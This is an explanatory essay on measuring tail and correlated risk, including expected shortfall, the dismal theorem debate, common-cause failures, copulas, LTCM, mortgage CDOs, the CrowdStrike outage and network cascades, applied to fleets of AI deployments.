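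The change has little effect if tails are thin. The standard uses the average of the worst 2.5% of cases. Under a bell curve, this average is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as the 99% VaR, which is 2.33 above. Under a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, the average is about 63% higher than the 99% VaR.

ES still has to be estimated from the same scarce data. A bank with 1,000 days of results bases its 99% ES on the ten worst days, and if the tail is heavy, one of those days can account for most of the average. ES is also harder to check than VaR, because the bank has to know whether the sizes of those few extreme losses are typical, as well as how many days had them.

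Extreme value theory lets analysts extend a tail beyond the data. They choose a high threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it. If the threshold is high enough, this distribution approximates those amounts well for a wide range of loss distributions. For heavy tails, the fit also gives an estimate of the exponent a.

Extrapolating to rarer losses is very sensitive to the estimated tail exponent, a. If the 1-in-100 loss is $33 million and the tail beyond it is Pareto, the 1-in-10,000 loss is $33 million × 100^(1/a). That is $153 million at a = 3, $330 million at a = 2 and $711 million at a = 1.5. A few dozen large losses may not be enough to tell these exponents apart.

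For AI systems with little history, Perrier suggests borrowing distributions from similar technologies. For a warehouse robot that picks goods, for example, the analyst starts with the known distribution of picking times for older machines, then adds a small probability that a time comes from a heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution instead. Experts choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail until there are enough incidents to estimate them. This makes the assumptions explicit, but until then the calculated tail risk is largely the experts' opinion.

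Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply expected shortfall and other coherent risk measures to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They prove that if an agent can take an irreversibly harmful action that reviewers cannot intercept, no amount of detection will bring the tail risk below a set limit, so the firm has to prevent the action. Their numerical parameters are illustrative, and they call calibration to real deployments the central open problem.

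A stress test doesn't require probabilities. The wholesaler could suppose that its purchasing agent orders ten times too much of everything for a week, calculate the loss and check whether it could survive. But a stress test only covers scenarios that someone has thought of. The countries whose risk registers had no entry for volcanic ash before 2010 would probably not have run a stress test for it either.

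### How far should tails govern decisions?

An organisation that cannot estimate its tail risk still has to decide how much to spend on protecting against it. The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus debated this problem for climate change.

Weitzman starts with a model in which the logarithm of future consumption, after climate damage, follows a bell curve. If economists knew the curve's standard deviation, disasters would be too improbable to matter much. But they have to estimate it from limited data, and averaging over its possible values turns the bell curve into a heavier-tailed distribution called Student's t. Suppose an analyst has five observations. If the estimated mean and standard deviation are exactly right, the probability of a result at least five standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. Allowing for errors in both estimates raises it to about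 1 in 190. With 30 observations, the probability is still about 1 in 60,000.

The model also assumes that people are risk averse, so an extra dollar is worth more to them when they are poor. As disasters get worse, the value of an extra dollar grows faster than the probability of the disaster shrinks. With any finite amount of data, the expected value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It requires that people estimate an uncertain spread from finite data, that losses have no known upper limit, and that risk aversion does not fade as consumption approaches zero.

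Weitzman did not believe that anyone should pay an infinite amount, so he made the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much people would give up to reduce a small risk of death. But the answer then depends on the floor. In one example, society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If society values survival at 1,000 times current consumption, it should give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. By the same formula, if it values survival at 100 times consumption, the figure is 33%.

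Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions fail in many uncertain situations. His 2010 paper explains that the theorem holds only if people regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society with that view would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, since societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

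The tail also has to be heavy enough to make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. Economists measure risk aversion with a number. At a value of 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. If the probability that consumption falls to 1/x of its former level declines like (1/x)^a, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if risk aversion is at least a. Nordhaus puts the threshold at a + 1. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value.

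Nordhaus used falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to estimate how heavy the tail of economic disasters has been. The exponent for all disasters was about 4.2, which is too high for the theorem to apply at ordinary levels of risk aversion. But for falls of more than 70% it was about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which he says is too low because his periods overlap. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia. This evidence supports Nordhaus, but the exponent for the very worst disasters could still be below 2.

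Nordhaus also argued that data from Antarctic ice cores put an upper limit of roughly 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out the infinite result. Weitzman (2009) had already argued in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that a limit on warming does not limit the damage to human welfare, and that any cap replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst sets the cap. But he conceded that the "overwhelming majority" of real cost-benefit analyses have thin tails, because the projects they assess put only a small part of society's wealth at risk.

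For organisations, the most useful part of the exchange may be a test that Nordhaus illustrates with building codes. Suppose engineers plan for a 1-in-100-year earthquake and forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. They then recalculate the safe distance for 1-in-1,000-year and 1-in-10,000-year earthquakes. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the tail hardly matters. If it grows but eventually levels off, the engineers have to include the tail. The dismal theorem describes a third case, where the distance grows from 200 to 400 to 1,000 metres and never levels off.

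The wholesaler could run the same test on its reserves. With a Pareto tail and a = 1.5, planning for a loss ten times rarer makes the required reserve 4.6 times as large. The reserve stops growing when the loss equals everything the firm owns, so the dismal theorem does not apply to its owners. The tail may still determine how much they should hold in reserve. But bankruptcy does not cap the harm to customers or the public. Weitzman included runaway computer systems in a short list of possible global catastrophes, though he considered climate change more worrying.

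The philosopher Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. If so, better loss data would narrow the dispute but not end it, because someone would still have to decide whether to plan for disasters that no data can rule out.

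## Why does diversification fail when risks share a cause?

A firm can suffer an extreme loss even if each failure in its portfolio is modest. The firm in the earlier example has 100 deployments, each with a 1% yearly chance of a failure that costs $10 million. If the failures are independent, the expected loss is $10 million a year and the 99% VaR is $40 million. Suppose instead that a tenth of each deployment's risk comes from one fault in the foundation model that all 100 share. Each year there is then a 0.1% chance that this fault appears and causes every deployment to fail at once. The remaining 0.9% risk for each deployment stays independent.

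The expected loss is still $10 million a year, with $1 million from the shared fault (0.1% × $1 billion) and $9 million from separate failures (100 × 0.9% × $10 million). The table shows the new loss distribution.

| Failures in the year | Loss | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 | $10 million | 36.7% | 77.2% |
| 2 | $20 million | 16.5% | 93.7% |
| 3 | $30 million | 4.9% | 98.6% |
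| 4 | $40 million | 1.1% | 99.7% |
| 5 to 99 | $50 million to $990 million | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 100 | $1 billion | 0.1% | 100% |

The running total still passes 99% at four failures, so the VaR is still $40 million. Expected shortfall (ES) does change. Of the worst 1% of years, a tenth now cost $1 billion each. Another 22% have five or more separate failures and cost about $52 million on average, and the remaining 68% cost $40 million:

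0.10 × 1,000 + 0.22 × 52 + 0.68 × 40 ≈ 139.

So the 99% ES is about $139 million, compared with about $44 million when all failures are independent.

An analyst who looked for the problem in the correlations would find little to worry about. The chance that two particular deployments both fail in a year is 0.1% plus 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.108%. If they were independent it would be 0.01%. The correlation is the difference between the two, divided by the variance of one deployment:

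r = (0.00108 − 0.0001) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.1.

Putting that into the variance formula correctly raises the standard deviation of the total from $9.9 million to about $33 million. But if the analyst then assumes a bell curve, the 99% VaR comes out at $86 million, more than twice the true figure. The $1 billion loss happens once in a thousand years, but it lies about 30 standard deviations above the mean, so a bell curve would put its chance at less than 1 in 10^200.

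### The beta-factor model

Engineers at nuclear plants have long used the same calculation, called the beta-factor model. They split a component's failure rate into a share β from a common cause and a share 1 − β from causes that affect only that component. In the example, β is 10%. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recommends the model.

Common causes limit the benefit of redundancy. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a 1% probability of failure. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together about once in 10,000 trials. If 10% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables every pump (β = 10%), both fail together about once in 900. Adding a third pump reduces the chance that all fail to one in a million if failures are independent, but only to about one in 1,000 with the common cause. Even ten pumps would still all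 fail about once in 1,000 trials.

The table shows what happens to the 100 deployments as β grows while each one's yearly risk stays at 1%.

| Share of risk from the common fault (β) | Expected loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $40 million | $44 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $40 million | $139 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $30 million | $517 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $0 | $1 billion |

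VaR falls as the danger rises, because when failures bunch together there are more years without any.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common fault disables every component. In the earlier example, the faulty date update broke only thirty of the hundred deployments. Risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use two finer models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The alpha-factor model gives separate probabilities to events that disable exactly one component of a group, exactly two, and so on. The multiple-Greek-letter model starts with a failure shared by at least two components, then gives the probability that it also affects a third, a fourth and so on.

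All of these models need data on shared failures. If a firm's records are too short to include one, the estimated correlation will be near zero. Nuclear engineers address this by pooling records from many plants. Firms that use AI could do the same, but a foundation model may be replaced before anyone has collected enough records.

### A floor that does not fall as the fleet grows

A firm might hope to dilute the shared fault by running more, smaller deployments. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this cannot work beyond a certain point. In their model each agent's loss has two parts, one from a shock that hits the whole fleet and one that is the agent's own and independent of everyone else's. As the number of agents grows, the ES of the average loss per agent tends to

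Mp/(1 − t) + u.

Here M is the average loss per agent from the shared shock, p is the probability of the shock, t is the confidence level (0.99 for a 99% ES), and u is the average loss per agent from independent failures. The formula does not include the number of agents.

By the law of large numbers, the independent losses average out to u, leaving only the shock, which causes a loss of M with probability p. If p is at most 1 − t, the worst 1 − t of cases include every shock, so the shock adds an average of Mp/(1 − t) to the loss in those cases. If p is larger, the worst cases are all shocks and the limit is M + u.

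For the fleet in the example, M is $10 million, p is 0.001 and u is about $90,000. The limit is $1 million + $90,000, or about $1.09 million per deployment, roughly eleven times the expected loss of $100,000. The ES per deployment is $1.39 million at 100 deployments and about $1.1 million at 10,000. Without a shared fault, the ES would fall from $440,000 to about $130,000 over the same range and keep falling towards $100,000.

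Nagaraj and Lee describe their result as the AI-agent counterpart of a standard result in bank lending, where a large loan book averages out the bad luck of single borrowers but remains exposed to a recession. Their numerical parameters are illustrative, so the theorem shows that a floor exists but not how high it is for any real fleet. If p is one in a million, the example's floor at the 99% level is only about 1% above the expected loss, although the rare year is just as ruinous.

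### Copulas and tail dependence

The analyst who assumed a bell curve had the right variance and the wrong shape. A copula allows more freedom, because it separates the size of each loss from the way losses move together. The analyst replaces every loss by its rank within its own distribution, so that 0.99 stands for a loss larger than 99% of that deployment's possible losses. The copula is the joint distribution of the ranks. Sklar's theorem, which Perrier applies to chains of AI and non-AI tasks, guarantees that any joint distribution F can be written in this form:

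F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)),

where F₁ to Fₙ are the separate loss distributions and C is the copula. The analyst can therefore fit each deployment's losses first and choose C afterwards.

The most common choice in finance was the Gaussian copula. To simulate the fleet with it, a computer draws one number per deployment from a bell curve, with a fixed correlation between every pair. A deployment fails if its number lands in the lowest 1%. Each deployment still has a 1% risk of failure, but failures coincide more often.

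The Gaussian copula is weak at modelling extreme losses that occur together. Tail dependence is the probability that one loss is extreme given that another is, in the limit of ever more extreme losses. In a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, if one loss is among its worst 1%, the other is among its own worst 1% about 13% of the time. For the worst 0.1%, the figure is about 5%, and it keeps falling toward zero as the losses become more extreme. It falls to zero for every correlation below 1, so sufficiently extreme losses are practically independent in this model.

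A t-copula behaves differently. The computer again draws correlated bell-curve numbers, but then divides all the numbers in one draw by the same random quantity. When that quantity happens to be small, every number becomes extreme together. A setting called the degrees of freedom, ν, governs how often this happens, and the lower it is, the stronger the effect. For correlation ρ the tail dependence is

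2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T is the cumulative probability of a t-distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to about 0.25. So two models can have the same correlation of 0.5 and disagree completely about whether the worst disasters coincide.

The choice matters for the 100 deployments because a model can match every pair of them and still be wrong about the whole fleet. Suppose an analyst fits a Gaussian copula to the fleet with the shared fault, matching both the 1% failure risk and the correlation of 0.1 between failures. This requires a correlation of about 0.45 between the underlying normal variables. The fitted model gives a 99% ES of roughly $250 million, which is more cautious than the true $139 million. But it also gives a chance of about 1 in 250 million that all 100 deployments fail in the same year, when the true chance is 1 in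 1,000.

A t-copula would give the worst years a higher probability, but an analyst would still have to choose ν based on the few joint extreme losses available. When analysts can identify the shared fault, such as one in a common foundation model, it is usually clearer to include that fault directly in the risk model and debate its probability.

### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost more than half its capital in the first eight months of 1998, despite holding very diverse investments. It looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart and bet that they would come back together. It started the year with $4.8 billion of its own capital, and in August it held over $125 billion in assets, most of them bought with borrowed money.

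The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management held bets that seemed unrelated. They involved Italian government bonds, US mortgage-backed securities, and the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that split the income of a single group in a fixed ratio. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed the fund's partners, reports in *Arbitrage* that correlations between positions over five years of data were typically 0.1 or lower. To be cautious, the partners used a correlation of about 0.3 in their risk model. The model predicted that the fund's value would vary by 14.5% a year, but the actual figure was 11%, so the model appeared to overstate the risk. The partners also ran stress tests for a stock-market crash and for the collapse of European monetary union.

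On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and declared a moratorium on debt payments. Investors everywhere moved to assets that were safer and easier to sell. In most of its trades, LTCM owned the riskier or less tradable asset in a pair and had sold the safer one short, so it lost money in many markets at once. In August it lost $1.8 billion of the $4.1 billion it had left. In late September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together fourteen firms, which put in about $3.6 billion and took a 90% stake in the fund.

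The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the fund was diversified across global markets but "not very well diversified as to strategy". Nearly all its positions were bets that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. The shared cause was investors' appetite for risk, which had barely changed during the years used to estimate the correlations. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, likewise blames reliance on short-term history and concentrated risk.

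But correlation cannot explain the whole loss. A yearly standard deviation of 14.5% corresponds to about 4.2% a month, and LTCM lost 44% in August, more than ten monthly standard deviations. Suppose it had held 100 equal positions and every correlation had jumped from 0.3 to 1. Its standard deviation would have risen by a factor of 1.8, and the August loss would still have been almost six of these larger standard deviations. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that losses in individual markets also far exceeded what was probable under conventional models. LTCM had also made itself more fragile by returning $2.7 billion to investors at the end of 1997, apparently without shrinking its positions.

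MacKenzie adds a different shared cause. LTCM's profits attracted imitators, who ended up with many of the same trades. In January 1998 one new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. MacKenzie describes the resulting overlap in positions across many firms as a "superportfolio". When some holders sold, prices moved against the rest and forced further sales. These forced sales were a cascade of the same general kind as the Flash Crash of 2010, but they could spread so widely only because so many firms already held the same positions. Historical correlations between Italian bonds and Shell shares could not have revealed this risk, because the two were connected through their owners.

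*Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, found that regulators, too, failed to address the links between industries, although they examined firms and markets within each one.

### Mortgage securities, 2007 and 2008

LTCM's model used correlations to measure risk. In the mortgage market, banks used assumptions about correlation to create securities, so any error in those assumptions was built into the securities.

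Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the process with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche loses its dollar only if both do. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time, a tenth as often as either bond. If defaults are perfectly correlated, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond.

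Banks then pooled junior tranches from different collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), as the first-round products were called, and divided them into tranches again to make a CDO-squared. In the two-bond example, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time. If a bank pools two such tranches, the new senior tranche fails 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%, of the time. The bank has turned two of the riskiest claims into one that is safer than the original bonds, provided that all the defaults are independent.

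Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to see how much depends on that. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that defaulted. Defaults within a pool had a correlation of 0.2, and defaults in different pools were independent. Each pool had a junior tranche that absorbed the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche that absorbed the next 6%, and a senior tranche that absorbed the rest. The 40 middle tranches then went into a CDO-squared with the same three layers. Coval and colleagues rated every tranche by its chance of loss, then changed the assumptions. The table leaves out the pluses and minuses that refine each grade. AAA is the safest, and anything below BBB counts as speculative.

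| Assumption | Senior tranche of a pool | Middle tranche of a pool | Middle tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Correlation of 0.4 | A | BB | B |
| Correlation of 0.6 | BBB | B | C |
| Default risk of 7.5% | AAA | B | BBB |
| Default risk of 10% | A | CCC | below the scale |

Changing the correlation moved losses from the junior tranche to the safer ones but left the expected loss on the bonds themselves unchanged, just as the shared fault left the firm's expected loss at $10 million. The second round of pooling magnified the effect, and a correlation of 0.6 cut the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's middle tranche by 25%. Errors in the default risk mattered as much, and a default risk of 10% cut that tranche's expected payoff by half.

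If anything, these figures understate the risk. The simulation kept the 40 pools independent of each other, whereas real pools held mortgages from the same regions and years, and all of them depended on house prices. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, 55% of CDOs by value had other structured products as collateral by 2006, up from 2.6% in 1998.

When house prices fell, the ratings collapsed. Merrill Lynch had underwritten 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007, and 27 of them fell to speculative grade. An index of BBB-rated mortgage securities, launched in early 2007, fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 by August 2008.

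Pooling thousands of mortgages did diversify away the risk that any one borrower would lose a job. Coval and colleagues explain that the remaining risk was almost entirely exposure to the economy as a whole, concentrated in the senior tranches that investors regarded as safest. They compare these tranches to underpriced catastrophe insurance that investors had sold against a deep recession. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem has the same structure, with u as the bad luck of individual borrowers and M as the fall in house prices.

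### Did the modellers know?

A popular explanation is that the mathematics was at fault. In *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) called the Gaussian copula the formula that killed Wall Street and argued that people ignored warnings about its limits because it was making them so much money. This explanation has some basis, because the standard rating software of Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's used copula models of this family.

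MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, drew on 114 interviews with market participants and found that many modellers had known the formula's flaws well before the crisis. They kept using it partly because a shared model let different firms and departments agree on what a security was worth. O'Neil (2012), a data scientist, responded to their work in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*. She thought too few people noticed the pressures on modellers inside banks that MacKenzie and Spears describe.

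Coval and colleagues report that Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, whose issuers paid for the ratings. In an email that US regulators later published, an analyst at one rating agency worried that its model missed half of a deal's risk and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Bank rules increased demand for AAA securities because banks needed only half as much capital for them as for other investment-grade securities.

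Ignorance also played a part. On a call in March 2007, Fitch staff told an investment firm that their model assumed house prices would rise by a low to mid single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. They said that if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach tranches rated AA or AAA. The staff could describe the shared cause, a sustained fall in house prices, precisely when asked, but their model assigned it no probability.

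A better copula would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Coval and colleagues recommend treating default rates and correlations as uncertain instead of fixed, and they acknowledge that banks could then create far fewer AAA securities. Anyone paid by the volume of such securities had a reason to prefer the simpler model. A team that has to show its employer's AI fleet is safe enough to expand may face a similar temptation when it chooses β.

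### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

The shared cause in the mortgage market built up over years, but on 19 July 2024 one arrived in a single file. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. It runs deep inside the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Just after 04:00 UTC, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a routine update describing new attack methods. The update made Falcon look for 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing input crashed the computer, and it usually crashed again on every restart.

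CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. But they were concentrated in large organisations, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments and broadcasters went off the air. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

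Before that morning, a record of computer failures at a hospital in England and an airline in Atlanta would have shown almost no correlation. By the counterfactual test, the crashes were compounding failures with a shared cause, because neither crash harmed the other organization and fixing one did not help fix the other. Some of the later damage was a cascade. Delta Air Lines kept cancelling flights for days after other airlines had recovered, because its crew-assignment system could not catch up.

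Extra machines running the same software would have given no protection, for the same reason that a tenth pump does not help when β is 10%. Variety did help, since computers running macOS or Linux kept working, as did Windows machines with another company's security product. A staged release would also have contained the fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these machines and waited an hour, the file would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for such updates, although each hour of delay leaves the remaining machines without protection against the new attacks the updates are meant to stop.

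This is probably the closest of the three cases to an AI fleet, because the supplier of a foundation model can also change thousands of customers' systems at once. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as one example of their common shock, with a probability p that does not depend on the size of the fleet. They argue that a deliberate attack is worse. If breaking into a model takes the same effort however many agents run on it, but the reward grows with the number of agents, a larger fleet attracts more attacks. Both p and the floor then rise as the fleet grows.

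### When everyone diversifies in the same way

The usual advice after such a case is to spread the risk over several suppliers. This is often right for one organisation, but if a whole industry does it, simultaneous failure can become more likely, as Wagner (2010) showed for banks in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises*.

In a simple example, two banks each have $100 to invest, and there are two independent assets. In a given year, $100 invested in either asset loses between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. A bank fails if it loses more than $90. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

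If both banks instead split their money equally between the two assets, each fails only if the losses per $100 on the two assets add up to more than $180. The probability of that is (20²/2)/100², or 2%, so each bank is now five times less likely to fail. But because their portfolios are identical, they always fail together, and the chance of a joint failure has doubled from 1% to 2%.

With separate assets, exactly one bank fails in 18% of years and both fail in 1%. With shared assets, both fail in 2% and neither fails alone. Sharing is therefore worse for society only if a joint failure does more than 18 times as much damage as a single one. That could be true if a surviving bank would take over a failed bank's customers but no one could do so when both fail, though it would almost certainly be false for two small wholesalers.

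Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) extended the analysis to more banks and assets in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. They found that when the cost to society grows faster than the number of failed banks, it is best for banks to hold different mixtures of assets, even though this makes each bank riskier than it needs to be. No bank has a reason to choose this on its own. A regulator who checks banks one at a time will push them toward the same portfolio, because the safest portfolio for one bank is the safest for all of them.

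Firms that buy AI could fall into the same pattern. Suppose every wholesaler in a country follows the same guidance and divides its deployments between the same two leading models. A bad update to either model then stops half of every wholesaler's deployments. If each wholesaler had used only one of the models, the update would have stopped all the deployments at some wholesalers and none at the others. Whether splitting is better depends on whether a wholesaler can keep trading at half capacity. The benefit also depends on the two models failing independently, and researchers have found that different models' errors often coincide.

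Agents may share a risk even if they all run on different models. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that if such agents suffer only independent shocks but take some account of what the others do, and their tendency to follow each other rises under stress, the expected shortfall of the average loss again has a floor above the expected loss, however large the fleet. The dependence comes from the agents' responses to each other, so it doesn't require a shared fault.

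## How does one failure set off others?

A cascade can start with a fault in a single system, and the loss depends on how far the damage spreads from there. This differs from a failure in which one cause hits many parties directly, where the loss depends on how many of them it reaches. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, crashed each computer separately.

### The branching ratio

If the branching ratio, R, is 0.5, one failure directly causes half a further failure on average, that half causes a quarter, and so on. When R is below 1, the average total, counting the first failure, is

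1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

That gives 2 failures at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. A risk register could allow for cascades by multiplying the expected loss from each initial failure by this number. If R is 0.1, the correction adds only 11%, which a firm could reasonably ignore.

The average hides a wide spread. The table assumes that each failure has many small, independent chances of causing others.

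| R | Average number of failures | Standard deviation | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 4.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1,000 | 7.1% |

Raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average number of failures, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the average by ten. At R = 1, each failure causes one more on average. Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin (2025) call this a critical branching process in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*. Most cascades still die out quickly, but the chance of reaching at least n failures falls only in proportion to 1/√n. It is about 8% for 100 failures and 0.8% for 10,000. This is a Pareto tail with a = 0.5, which makes the mean number of failures infinite, even though each failure may be small.

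R is hard to measure accurately. Suppose a firm investigates 50 failures and finds that they directly caused 45 others. Its best estimate of R is 0.9, but the 95% range runs from about 0.63 to 1.17. A fault leads to fewer than three failures on average at the lower end of that range, but can bring down more than a quarter of a large network at the upper end.

### Outbreaks in large networks

When R is above 1, the sum no longer converges, and the size of the network sets the limit. Let S be the share of a large random network that fails in a major outbreak. A system survives if none of the failed systems passes the failure to it. On average RS of them would do so, and when many links each carry a small chance, the probability that none does is exp(−RS). So 1 − S = exp(−RS), or

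S = 1 − exp(−RS).

When R is at most 1, the only solution is S = 0. S rises to about 18% at R = 1.1, 31% at R = 1.2 and 58% at R = 1.5.

S is also the probability that a single failure at a random point starts a major outbreak. At R = 1.2, 69% of initial failures therefore die out after doing little damage. A firm that has three initial failures has about a one in three chance of seeing all of them die out, and might then wrongly conclude that its systems are safe.

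Nagaraj and Lee apply this standard result to AI agents in their Theorem 2.7. They place links between agents at random, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with the same probability. R is the average number of links per agent multiplied by that probability. If each agent has eight links and each link transmits 15% of the time, R is 1.2. Reducing transmission to 12% lowers R to 0.96 and eliminates major outbreaks. Using different models for different agents could achieve this if a fault or attack that works on one model often fails on another.

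The theorem also shows that if a firm splits its agents into m equal, isolated segments, an outbreak that starts in one can reach at most S/m of the fleet. With R = 1.2 and four segments, the limit is about 8% instead of 31%. This assumes that R stays the same inside each segment. If the firm cuts the links between segments without adding new ones, each agent loses three-quarters of its links and R falls to 0.3, so the protection is stronger than the theorem guarantees.

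The protection is weaker if failures start in several places. Nagaraj and Lee note that an attacker who enters all four segments can recover the full 31%. A faulty model update could have the same effect. The formulas also apply to the limit of very large networks, so they are only a rough guide for the wholesaler's 100 deployments. At R = 0.99, for instance, they give an average of 100 failures, which would be the whole fleet. Real networks may also have a few systems with far more links than the rest. A cascade that reaches one of these spreads faster than the average number of links would suggest.

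Shared causes and cascades can reinforce each other. Suppose a bad update makes 1% of a large network fail at once, and those failures then spread. Nagaraj and Lee derive a formula that gives the total share of the network that fails, which is about 7% at R = 0.9 and 35% at R = 1.2. Halving the initial failures to 0.5% reduces these totals to about 4% and 33%. Preventing initial faults therefore helps much more when R is below 1, while a firm with R above 1 has to reduce the spread itself.

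### Overloads and mutual dependence

So far we have assumed that each failure has the same chance of causing others, however many have already happened. But when a line fails in a power grid, its load shifts to the remaining lines, so every failure makes the next more likely.

Suppose five parallel lines each carry 70 megawatts (MW) and can carry up to 90. If one fails, the other four carry 87.5 MW each and keep working. If two fail, the other three would have to carry about 117 MW each, so they disconnect as well. An engineer who had seen only single failures would estimate R as zero. Grid operators try to keep the grid in a state where any single failure is harmless, a standard they call N−1.

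Suppose each line has an independent 1% chance of failing in any week. Two or more lines then fail in the same week about once every 20 years, and overload the others, which fail too. If demand rises by 7%, to 75 MW per line, a single failure causes all five lines to fail, because the remaining four would have to carry 93.75 MW each. This happens about once every 20 weeks.

In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), Motter and Lai modeled how one failure can spread through a large network. Each node's load is the number of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through it, and its capacity is its initial load plus a fixed percentage (*Critical phenomena in complex networks*, 2007). Removing one node changes the shortest routes, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails. This repeats until no node is overloaded. Motter and Lai found that in networks where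 a few nodes carry much of the traffic, disabling one of those nodes could trigger a large cascade.

An overload can also appear far from the original fault. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the same model to the British high-voltage grid and gives an example in which the next lines to fail are far from the first. Watching only the lines next to a failed one would therefore not be enough to detect the spread.

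Networks that depend on each other can collapse more suddenly than a single network. A power station may need a communication network to control it, and that network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks in which each node needs a partner in the other. When nodes fail in the first network, their partners in the second fail too. Those failures cut other nodes off from the main part of the second network, and the partners of the cut-off nodes then fail in the first. The damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail. The 2003 blackout in Italy motivated the model, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017).

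A single random network keeps a large connected part as long as its nodes have more than one link each on average. Two interdependent networks need about 2.45. The connected share P of a single network with k links per node follows the outbreak formula, P = 1 − exp(−kP). In the interdependent case, a node has to be connected in both networks, so

P = (1 − exp(−kP))².

When k falls from 2.5 to 2.4, the share of nodes still working in the interdependent networks drops abruptly from about 62% to zero. Either network alone would keep 88% of its nodes connected at k = 2.4, because a single network declines gradually as k falls.

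A single network withstands random failures better if some nodes have many links and others have few. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that this unevenness makes two interdependent networks more vulnerable, because a well-connected node in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

### The North American blackout, 14 August 2003

The August 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid.

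| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A generating unit near Cleveland shuts down, so the area needs more power from elsewhere. |
| 14:14 | The alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room fails. |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects while carrying 44% of its rated load. |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree at 88% of its rated load. |
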